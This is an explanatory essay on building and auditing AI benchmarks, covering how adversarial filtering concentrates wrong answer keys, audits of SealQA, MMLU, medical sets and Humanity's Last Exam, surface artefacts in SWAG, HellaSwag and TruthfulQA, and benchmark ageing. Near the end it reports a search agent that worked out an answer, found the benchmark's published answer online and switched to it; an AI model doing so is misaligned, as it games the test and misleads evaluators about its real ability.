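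Later work found that a different kind of extra effort, verification, clearly helped. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a research agent with and without two added verification components. One checks individual steps and pushes the agent to explore alternatives to its first idea. The other reviews all the evidence, sends the agent back if there isn't enough, and chooses the best-supported answer. With verification, Seal-0 accuracy rose from 53.0% to 61.3%, averaged over eight runs.

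That gain is about nine questions, and averaging makes a lucky run a much less likely explanation. The gain doesn't contradict the original experiment, because verification can send the agent back for new evidence, while a higher effort setting may only make the model think more about the same pages. The claim that extra reasoning doesn't help is too broad, but letting a model think for longer may still achieve little.

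### What later scores change

GPT-5 scored 43.2% on Seal-0 in the revised SealQA paper, three times o3's score. The table compares the paper's figures with those in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (March 2026) and in Pang, Su and colleagues' October 2026 report in *Glasseek*.

| Model | SealQA paper (%) | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 14.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 43.2 | 51.4 | – |
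| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | 49.5 |
| Glasseeker-9B | – | – | 50.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 57.4 | – |
| MiroThinker-H1 | – | 61.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 61.3 |

The highest score is 61.3% (68 of the 111 questions). The October comparison leaves out the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, so the best current systems may do better. Developers reported many of the figures themselves, using different set-ups, which probably explains why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each have two scores six to eight points apart.

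Set-up matters even more on Seal-Hard. GPT-5 scored 63.8% on it with ChatGPT's search tool, while the newer GPT-5.4 got only about a quarter of Selvam and Ghosh's sample right, using an agent that averaged fewer than three searches per question. Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.6 Luna up to 100 turns, and it scored between 64.6% and 72.0% on the full set, depending on the software it used to read the web.

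These results show that search doesn't hurt every reasoning model. GPT-5 mini answered 7 of the Seal-0 questions without search and 46 with it, so DeepSeek-R1's losses reveal a problem with particular models and ways of searching. However, the GPT-5 models may have found the answers online, because the researchers tested them after publishing SealQA and couldn't prevent this. Three 2026 projects that ran their own agents on SealQA guarded against this by blocking pages on Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset.

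Much of the original difficulty also came from how models were trained. Pang and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that scored 28.8% on Seal-0. Training on examples of successful searches raised its score to 34.2%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 50.0%. So a small model can learn to answer many questions that much larger models got wrong in 2025.

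The results also no longer support the conclusion that leading models lag behind people. GPT-5.6 Luna's best score on Seal-Hard equals the 72% that the best person achieved with the supplied pages, though that person answered only 50 questions, which seem to have been harder than average. The later scores also help identify unclear questions, because a question is more likely to be answerable as written if a model gives the expected answer without access to the published answers. A builder looking for faulty questions should start with those that every strong model still misses.

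## Wrong and unclear answer keys among the survivors

An adversarial filter keeps most questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. It discards most questions with correct keys, because the models can answer them. A small share of wrong keys in the candidate pool can therefore become a large share of the benchmark.

Suppose 3% of the keys in a pool of 10,000 items are wrong. The filter models all miss the same 95% of the items with wrong keys and the same 5% of the items with correct keys. The last column shows the results if that 5% is 1% instead.

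| | Candidate pool | Survivors (5% missed) | Survivors (1% missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 300 | 285 | 285 |
| Correct key | 9,700 | 485 | 97 |
| Share with wrong keys | 3% | 37% | 75% |

The general formula is:

Share of survivors with wrong keys = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × c)

Here e is the share of wrong keys in the pool, w is the chance that every filter model misses an item with a wrong key, and c is the same chance for an item with a correct key. Filtering multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by w/c, which is 19 in the first case and 95 in the second.

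The same 285 bad items survive in both cases. Better filter models remove more of the good items and leave the bad ones, so the share of bad items among the survivors grows as models improve. If models could answer every valid question in the pool, all the survivors would be bad items.

The calculation assumes that every key is either right or wrong and that nobody checks the survivors. It doesn't assume that models fail independently, because w and c already describe how often they all fail together. The 95% is the most doubtful figure, because a model can match a wrong key by guessing or by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. A shared mistake is a real possibility when the key began as a silver label from a similar model. But even if only half the items with wrong keys survived, those items would make up 24% of the survivors in the first case.

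### Auditing the questions that every model misses

A set of medical questions can be used to test this reasoning. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve models answered 1,448 questions correctly, and all twelve missed 107, which are the only questions a strict filter using the same models would have kept.

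A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys of the 107 questions, another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and a random 60 that all twelve had solved. Nananukul and Kejriwal shuffled the three groups together and hid the models' answers. The auditor answered each question itself before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every reported flaw, which counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

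| Questions | Audited | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed | Total flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 | 65 (61%) |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 | 60 (13%) |
| Solved by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flaws are about as concentrated as the calculation predicts. The auditor found flaws in 125 of the 3,076 questions (4%), and in 61% of those that every model missed. The odds of a flaw are about 37 times as high among the missed questions as in the whole collection. The true factor is probably lower, because nobody audited the other 2,464 questions, and some of them must have flaws too.

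The assumed 95% survival rate for bad items looks too high for this collection. All twelve models missed the same 18 of the 22 questions (82%) whose keys the auditor judged plainly wrong, but only 65 of all 125 flawed questions (52%), probably because a model can easily choose the listed answer to an ambiguous question by chance. Of those 65, 46 had an equally defensible alternative answer or unclear wording, so a builder who looks only for false answers will overlook most of them.

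One of the missed questions asks whether the Barthel index "alone" is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The index rates how well a patient manages everyday activities. The keyed answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no. Other missed questions depend on whether a qualified research finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", and some have typing errors that garble the options.

Removing all 125 flawed questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Flaws at this rate do limited harm in an unfiltered benchmark, but in a benchmark made up of the 107 missed questions, most of the questions would be flawed.

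The main weakness of this evidence is that a model did the auditing. It may make the same mistakes as the twelve models it was checking, and so reject sound keys. It found no flaws among the solved questions, but it could have missed some. If a key contains a false fact that every model has also learned, the auditor has probably learned it too and will approve the key. Even if it missed nothing, finding no flaws in a random sample of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged questions for clinicians to review and don't call them confirmed errors.

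In a study released on 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. People checked these 69 keys and found 63 wrong; the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases.

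One of the disputed questions asks what happens to American net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports an entertainment system from China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier expert review of the benchmark, had already found 34 of the 63 wrong keys. It had corrected 85 keys among the questions that Yue and Vance used, so unanimous disagreement with the key missed the other 51, or 60%. Such disagreement is a good sign that something is wrong with a question, but a builder who checks only the questions where it occurs will leave many errors in place.

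The evidence from MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images, is weaker. MMStar's builders had filtered out questions that language models could answer without seeing the picture. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models and found 134 questions (8.9%) on which all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. They call these questions candidates for review. On 17 of them, only two models gave a readable answer. The rate was highest, at 14.4%, for questions about fine visual detail. This may be because small models misread the same details or because more of the keys are wrong, but nobody has reviewed the questions to find out.

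An earlier version of their program hid disputes by filling in missing model answers from the answer key. Fixing that mistake multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

### Why agreement among models does not prove a key wrong

Models often choose the same wrong answer, so a builder cannot safely replace a key just because enough models reject it, even if the MMLU study seems to support doing so.

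*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, an expert-written science test. For each pair, it counted how often the models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The last column shows how often such matches would happen if the models kept their preferences for particular option letters but otherwise erred independently.

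| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The models also tended to repeat these wrong answers when asked again, so most of the answers weren't random errors. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong. A builder who filtered with these four models would keep all six, and might then take the models' agreement as proof that the keys were bad.

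These numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. Nearly all research on shared errors also counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the key, which is a problem when the key is faulty. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. Opus 4.7 matched the key on only 58% of the GPQA questions, well below what leading models usually score on this test, so faults in the questions or the set-up may explain some of the agreement.

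The same difficulty applies to Liu (2026). *LLMs as a Jury* measured how often four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. They did so on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but on none of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics exam. Wrong answers in mathematics can be almost any number, so models are unlikely to give the same one unless they share a specific mistake. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to models choosing the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MMLU-Pro has up to ten options and chance agreement should be rarer than with four. Shared misconceptions and wrong answer keys are both plausible causes, but they can't be distinguished by the agreement rate.

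External evidence separates wrong answers from correct ones better than further questioning does. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looks at medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agree. Judged by the answer keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on the much harder MedXpertQA. Telling the model to argue against its answer changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved documents that contradicted its answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers on the three benchmarks, but only 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Most of the wrong answers still stood, so when a model's answer doesn't change under challenge, that isn't good evidence that the key is wrong.

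Agreement among models is even less informative when the builder has selected questions for their confusing search results. Of the 770 survivors in the first calculation, 285 have wrong keys. Suppose that all the models give the same alternative answer on 40% of the items with wrong keys (114 items) and 5% of the items with correct keys (24 items). A disputed key is then wrong 83% of the time. If misleading web pages lead the models to the same wrong answer on 40% of the correctly keyed items too, 194 correct keys are disputed instead of 24. A disputed key is then wrong only 37% of the time, the same rate as for a survivor picked at random.

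SealQA looked for questions of this kind. Models that answer 1729 to the question about the smallest cube agree with each other and with most of the web, but a proof shows that they are wrong. The MMLU result of 63 out of 63 came from ordinary exam questions, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from a benchmark like SealQA.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, built by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is the best-known case of builders filtering questions first and reviewing them afterwards. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. The top 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone whose question made the final set could become a co-author.

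These rewards attracted experts, but they also favoured mistakes. A sound question earned nothing if models could answer it, while one with an accidentally wrong key easily passed the model test and then needed only human approval. Graduate-level reviewers gave initial feedback, organisers and experts then had to approve each question, and the public could report problems after the release.

In 2025 outside researchers estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. In response, Phan and colleagues ran a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions and revised their preprint. They estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, and argued that this was in line with other expert-level tests and with how often physicians disagree.

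The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A reviewer who disagrees with a key may be wrong, and the rate also depends on whether one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. Neither figure covers the whole exam. But the 18% is close to the rate in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, where 16 of 99 physics questions had bad keys.

Error rates this high don't require careless contributors. About 13,000 of 70,000 logged attempts, or 19%, got past the models. If 95% of the questions with wrong keys got past, and reviewers caught none of them, an initial error rate of 3.5% would produce an 18% error rate among the survivors, and 5.9% would produce 30%. Those initial rates are similar to the 5% and 6.5% that researchers have found in GSM8K and MMLU. Reviewers presumably caught some errors, so the initial rate was probably higher. The estimate is also rough because contributors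 often submitted several versions of a question.

The remaining errors in the answer keys matter more now that models score much higher. The best score on the full exam was 8% in early 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If 18% of all the keys were wrong and the model never matched a wrong key, it could score at most 82%, and wrong keys would account for about 70% of its remaining failures. The real proportion could be quite different, since the 18% applies only to some subjects.

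The organisers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). Comparing this with the 74.2% doesn't show whether the refined set is easier or harder than the original, because the two scores come from different models and set-ups.

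### When the truth itself is unclear

Some of the disagreement over Humanity's Last Exam concerns questions that experts answer differently. Selecting questions with confusing search results brings in more of these, because web pages often conflict for good reasons. A benchmark builder has to work out why the pages conflict before correcting an answer key.

A fact is disputed when credible sources contradict each other and no available evidence settles the matter, so more checking won't produce a reliable key. The builder can drop the question or change it to ask what a particular source reports, such as the number of deaths according to a named official inquiry. The revised question has one correct answer, but it tests whether a model can find and follow that source rather than whether it can weigh conflicting ones.

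Some questions have more than one correct answer. For example, the Colosseum is in both Rome and Italy. One sign of such a question is that a reviewer can defend another answer without arguing that the key is wrong. The auditor in the medical study marked 22 of the 107 missed questions as having more than one correct answer. Benchmark builders can fix these questions by narrowing them until only one answer fits, or by listing every acceptable answer and making sure the grader uses the list.

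An answer can also change after someone writes the key. Older pages then support the key and newer ones contradict it, so sorting the search results by date helps. The key to SealQA's question about the latest award that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won together will be wrong once they win another. When builders take months to assemble a pool, an answer may change before the filtering. Models that search will then find the new answer and fail to match the old key, so the filter will keep the item.

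A question with a false premise asks about something that doesn't exist or never happened. Search engines usually return pages about the nearest real thing, and those pages may all agree with each other. Such questions are fair if the writer knows the premise is false and the answer key gives credit for pointing it out. If the writer hasn't noticed, a model that corrects the premise is marked wrong, while one that accepts the premise can be marked right.

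Missing information causes a similar problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) gave 15 models questions from statistics exams, one at a time. Seven questions on a high-school exam referred to other questions, and some of these required an earlier result that wasn't in the prompt. Some models replied that they didn't have enough information. The scoring counted this as wrong, even when the question couldn't be answered from the prompt and this was the best possible reply.

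### A procedure for checking the keys

A builder can catch most of these faults by checking in this order:

1. Filter the pool, then check every survivor. Mix in a control sample, which is a random sample of the items that the filter rejected, without telling the reviewers which items are which.
2. Give a reviewer the question without the key, and have the reviewer search for the answer and save the supporting pages.
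3. If the reviewer's answer differs from the key, have another reviewer examine the evidence for both. Accept an item only if a source supports its key and a deliberate search has found no other correct answer.
4. Record the date on which the key was correct. If the answer could change, put a date in the question or schedule another check.
5. Correct the key if the evidence clearly supports a different answer. Drop the item if the dispute remains. Then rescore every model from its saved answers.

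Checking keys after filtering takes much less work than checking them before. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong keys. If they check the whole pool in the first calculation, they examine 10,000 items and leave 60 wrong keys, of which 57 survive the filter. If they check only the survivors, they examine 770 items and also leave 57 wrong keys. Either way, 57 of the remaining 542 items, or 10.5%, have wrong keys. This comparison assumes that reviewers do equally well in both cases, but survivors are harder for people too. For instance, human agreement with the keys fell after AFLite filtering, so each survivor deserves more review time.

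Reviewers should answer each question without seeing the key, because someone who has seen it will tend to look for a page that supports it, and a question with confusing search results often has one. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes how this was done for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One person wrote each question and answer, and a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The builders kept the question only if the two answers agreed. They also filtered by model failure, but only required at least one of four model responses to be wrong.

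A third person then answered 1,000 of the 4,326 questions and agreed with the key on 94.4%. The builders examined the disagreements and traced half of them to mistakes by the third person or in the grading. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, had real problems, such as ambiguous wording or websites that gave conflicting answers.

That is far better than Humanity's Last Exam, although SimpleQA's questions are also much easier to check. SimpleQA Verified still removed 12% of the questions it examined because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. The two percentages are compatible because a key can be correct even if some source contradicts it. SimpleQA Verified removed doubtful questions even if that meant losing good ones, which is reasonable when thousands are available.

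Keeping only the questions on which people agree with the key discards valid questions that a reviewer finds too hard. Suppose a reviewer working without the key correctly answers 80% of the 485 good survivors, and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 5% of the 285 bad ones. Keeping only the matches would leave 388 good items and 14 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys would fall from 37% to 3.5%. But it would also remove 97 good items, probably the hardest. With questions like SealQA's, where people matched the key on only 39% of questions in an open search, it would remove most of the benchmark. A disagreement should therefore lead to another review instead of automatic removal.

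Models can help decide which items people should check first. In Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a model receives the question, the official key and several example responses, and judges whether the item is valid. If it isn't, the model names the type of fault and gives a short reason, which human experts then review. This is especially useful for finding grading faults, such as marking a correct answer wrong because it takes an unexpected form, because the model can see other models' responses. But the model also sees the key before it judges the item, so the method suits an initial sort better than a final decision. For the reasons above, it is safer to have the model commit to its own answer first, as in the medical audit.

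A simpler sorting rule is to count how many models matched the key. McGee and colleagues checked every multiple-choice question that at most one of their 15 models had answered correctly. They found and corrected two wrong keys, both on the high-school exam. The other questions, which were the majority even on this unfiltered test, were difficult, depended on an image, or needed information from another question. Deleting every question with a near-zero score would therefore have removed the difficult ones too.

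Corrections can change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on one benchmark before researchers revised the questions and second afterwards. Large changes in rank are most likely when most of the models have similar scores, because a few bad questions can outweigh the real differences between models.

How a builder chooses items for checking can also bias the result. If people check a key only when models' answers differ from it, every correction will tend to raise the models' scores. Wrong keys that the models happen to match will never be reviewed, and the models will keep the credit. The control sample is meant to find these keys among the items the filter rejected, which include those that models "solved" by making the same mistake as the key writer. If a builder rewords a question, the item has to go through the filter again, because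 making a question clear may also make it easy.

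## Artefacts, overfitting to the filter and ageing after release

Even when every answer key is correct, a model can score well without understanding the questions by using artefacts, such as a tendency for correct options to be longer or wrong ones clumsier. Builders often filter questions to remove artefacts, but a filter removes only the patterns its own models can detect, and a stronger model may find others. A stronger model did find such patterns in SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense, which led to its successor, HellaSwag.

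### How BERT solved SWAG

Each question in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings. In one question, a woman sits at a piano on stage, and the correct ending has her set her fingers on the keys. *SWAG* takes the correct endings from real captions and uses a language model to write the wrong ones, because people who write wrong answers tend to leave stylistic patterns in them.

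The filter replaced wrong answers instead of discarding whole questions. The language model wrote 1,023 endings for each caption. A classifier built from four simpler ones learned to tell real endings from machine-written ones by clues such as length and word choice. The program trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. When the classifier easily identified a machine-written ending, the program replaced that ending with another that the classifier scored as more likely to be real. The program then split the questions afresh and repeated the process until the classifier did little better than chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and any machine-written ending they preferred to the real one. The 113,000 questions cost $23,000, or about 20 cents each.

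Groups of five people answered 88% of a sample correctly by voting, and the best model scored 59.2%. A model that saw only the endings reached about 43%, an early warning sign because guessing would give 25%. Zellers and colleagues wrote that subtle artefacts probably remained because their filter was based only on style.

Within months of SWAG's release, BERT, a stronger language model from Google, scored 86.7% on it. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why by training and testing BERT on versions of SWAG with less and less information.

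| What BERT saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7 |
| Endings only | 74.8 |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4 |

BERT still beat the best earlier model when it was given no caption and the words in each ending were shuffled, even though the earlier model had the caption and all the text in its original order. BERT had mostly learned which words a machine tends to use.

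The team then reran the filter with BERT in place of the simple classifiers. When the original language model wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the replacement endings had the same telltale style. When GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote them, accuracy fell below 30%. A better filter therefore helped little until a better generator wrote the wrong answers.

HellaSwag used GPT to write endings and BERT to filter them. The questions came from video captions and advice on the how-to website WikiHow. The filter kept many endings that fooled BERT but were also reasonable answers, so at first people could answer only 60% of the caption questions. Crowd workers replaced these endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94% but also made the questions easier for BERT. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

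### What later audits found in HellaSwag

Models have since closed most of that gap. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, answers about 92% of HellaSwag questions correctly when it sees all four options, according to an audit that Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues first posted in 2025. Their audit is also titled *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* but is unrelated to the Icelandic one.

The auditors had Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and people checked a sample of the labels. According to the labels, 69% of the questions had grammatical errors or typos in their wrong endings, while only 24% had them in the correct ending. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible, such as advice to improve a car seat's colour with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". More than one ending was good in 8% of the questions.

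HellaSwag's wrong endings were meant to strike people as nonsense, so the 85% is not an error rate. The endings are a problem only if they are nonsense regardless of the question, because a model can then reject them without reading it. To test this, Chizhov and colleagues deleted the question and left the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell from about 92% to 70%, so it kept roughly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Models also repeated many of their wrong choices, which makes it unlikely that they had simply memorised the answers.

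HellaSwag can still separate weak models from strong ones, but much of what it measures is the ability to recognise bad text. Its builders filtered the wrong endings with the best model they could get. BERT often chose those endings in 2019, but current models can detect their clumsy writing.

### Removing surface clues from TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a similar problem. Its current version pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. In *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart without seeing the question. Using only six features of the answer, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of wording, it picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the strongest clue. When a question invites a misconception,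 the truthful reply often begins by denying it.

Namjoo and colleagues mainly measured these clues by AUC, the area under a curve that plots a classifier's hits against its false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For example, if two correct answers score 0.8 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

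Namjoo and colleagues' clean-up program finds the pair of answers that most strengthens the overall pattern, removes it, refits the classifier and repeats. Once the AUC is 0.53 or lower, the program restores any pairs it can without exceeding that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. They compared this set with sets of the same size chosen at random or by AFLite, which removes items that simple classifiers can predict from embeddings.

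| How the 476 pairs were chosen | AUC of the six-feature classifier |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.715 |
| AFLite | 0.603 |
| Targeted clean-up | 0.528 |

AFLite removed about half of the measured leakage, and the clean-up removed nearly all of it. But the comparison favours the clean-up, because the clean-up program minimised the same measure that the table reports. AFLite may have removed other clues that the six features don't capture. A fair comparison would score both sets with a classifier that neither method had used.

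A separate experiment gives some independent evidence. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions with the usual clues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, more hedged and more negative. They then trained nine classifiers, built on various language models, to recognise true answers. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% on the reversed questions after training on all of TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Five of the nine improved by more than chance would explain, and their accuracy on naturally written questions hardly changed. Even so, 45% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the reversed clues were still misleading the Llama classifier. The six-feature classifier got every reversed question wrong, even after training on the cleaned set.

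### How to test for artefacts

These studies suggest three kinds of test, and a builder should run each on both the candidate pool and the surviving questions. If a shortcut works better on the surviving questions, the filter or the later checking has probably strengthened it.

The simplest test for artefacts is an answer-only baseline, in which a model receives the options without the question and should do no better than chance. For questions without options, such as SealQA's, the nearest equivalent is to delete the part of the question that determines the answer and check whether the model still gives that answer.

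A surface-feature classifier shows which features distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. It is especially useful when a program has written the wrong answers. In HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and invented answers, the accurate answers average 2.3 words and the invented ones 11.2. The six features separate them with an AUC of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and has the same flaw.

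The two tests can disagree. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, the six features give an AUC of 0.509, barely better than guessing. Yet in Chizhov and colleagues' audit, Gemma 3 12B answered 77% of PIQA items correctly without seeing the questions and 86% when it saw them. The model must be using something other than length and negation. It may have found a subtler artefact, or it may know that one of the two options would be silly for almost any purpose. The second would be real physical knowledge, so a high answer-only score is a reason to inspect the items before deleting them.

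Passing an answer-only test can also be weak evidence that a benchmark is free of artefacts. WinoGrande's options are usually single words, such as two names, so they give a model almost no information without the sentence. An answer-only test would miss any artefact in the sentence itself.

The third kind of test is to paraphrase the correct and incorrect answers, keeping their meaning, so that length, tone and negation no longer favour either. A model that relies on meaning should score about the same. Someone has to check the new wording, because a paraphrase can change which answer is right.

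Filtering can also create a shortcut by itself. The retrieval solver got every question in ARC's Challenge Set wrong, so a test-taker can run the solver, rule out its choice and guess among the other three options, which raises the expected score from 25% to about 33%. If the co-occurrence solver chose a different wrong option, ruling out both raises the chance of a correct guess to 50%. A model trained on questions from the same filter could learn a similar shortcut without the developer intending it, by avoiding the kind of option that the filter model tends to choose.

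### Two meanings of overfitting

People use "overfitting" for two problems with filtered benchmarks. In the first, the items fit the quirks of the particular model used to filter them. In the second, developers fit their models to the builder's method by training on items produced in the same way.

To test whether a benchmark is overfitted to its filter, a builder can filter the same pool again with an unrelated model and run several models on both sets, using fresh attempts. If models A and B each score 30% on the questions selected by their own failures and 50% on those selected by the other's, much of the difficulty is specific to the filter. The choice of filter matters less if models not used for filtering score about the same on both sets and rank in the same order.

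HellaSwag ran a version of this test on the WikiHow questions before people had checked them. BERT-Large scored about 41% on questions it had filtered itself and 63% on questions filtered by BERT-Base, a related model with a third as many parameters. So a good part of the difficulty depended on which model did the filtering. But the questions were not hard for BERT alone, since BERT-Large was still the best system tested on the finished benchmark, where the others scored between 31% and 42%. ARC's retrieval solver is a more extreme case, since changing only the text collection it searched raised its score from 1% to 20%.

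Detecting overfitting to a benchmark's recipe requires new items made in a different way. SWAG and HellaSwag allow such a test because they contain the same kind of question but were made with different generators and filters. On HellaSwag's validation questions, BERT scored 46.7% after training on HellaSwag and 34.6% after training on SWAG. The SWAG-trained model scored only 28% on the WikiHow questions, a type of text that SWAG lacks. New topics within the same recipe lowered BERT's score much less, by only about five points on HellaSwag questions about activities missing from its training data.

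The risk is greater when a program builds the benchmark, because the same program can produce unlimited training data. The test in *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is open to this risk. Each of its 1,858 items pairs an experiment from a published machine-learning paper with a version into which a model has inserted one flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The original is always the better design, so any sign of editing reveals the answer. One of the automatic checks looks for unnatural prose and similar cues, but Ebadian and colleagues warn that models trained on the benchmark could still learn surface cues from its construction. They have published only part of the data and have not released the program. The published files contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers exclude the files from training data and helps others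 detect them there.

Holding back the program makes the recipe harder to copy but also harder for outsiders to inspect. A builder can check whether models have learned the recipe or seen the original items by having people write a fresh set of questions on the same subjects. The fresh questions may be harder or easier than the originals, so the comparison needs a baseline from models that predate the benchmark. If an older model scores 5 points lower on the fresh set and a newer one scores 15 points lower, the extra 10 points suggest that the newer model had learned the recipe or seen the items. This check works only if the older model scores well above zero on the original set, because otherwise its score has no room to fall.

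### How a search-based benchmark ages

A test that uses the live web changes even if nobody edits the questions. Pages vanish, new ones appear, and search engines reorder the results. A question chosen for its misleading results becomes easy if a popular page corrects the error.

About a quarter of SealQA's answers typically change within a year, so if half of those changed and nobody updated the keys, about 13% of the questions would have outdated keys. Questions can also stop testing search once models can answer them from memory. Without search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 23.5% of the questions whose answers last changed before 2024, but none of those whose answers changed in 2025. Later models have trained on text from 2025, so they can probably answer some of that second group without searching.

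Once released, the benchmark can also turn up in search results. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA in May and June 2025. They recorded how often the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with its answers, from Hugging Face. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, found the published one and switched to it.

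| Benchmark | Questions for which an agent retrieved a copy (%) |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4 |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2 |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2 |

Han and colleagues summarise these rates as about 3%. When they blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. For Humanity's Last Exam, this implies an effect of roughly half a point on the total score (0.034 × 15), which matters only when models are nearly tied.

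The true rate could be higher, because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses that contained a benchmark's name and missed copies on blogs and in papers. It could also be lower, because "hle", the abbreviation for Humanity's Last Exam, is part of words such as "athlete", so the check could match unrelated addresses. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages at the time, possibly because their tools couldn't read the dataset previews. Agents now search for much longer, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones.

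The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were behind access controls, but other users had already uploaded open copies, and some had removed the canary strings.

Scores also depend on the search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* compares models that search the same fixed documents with either BM25, a traditional method that matches words, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
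|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

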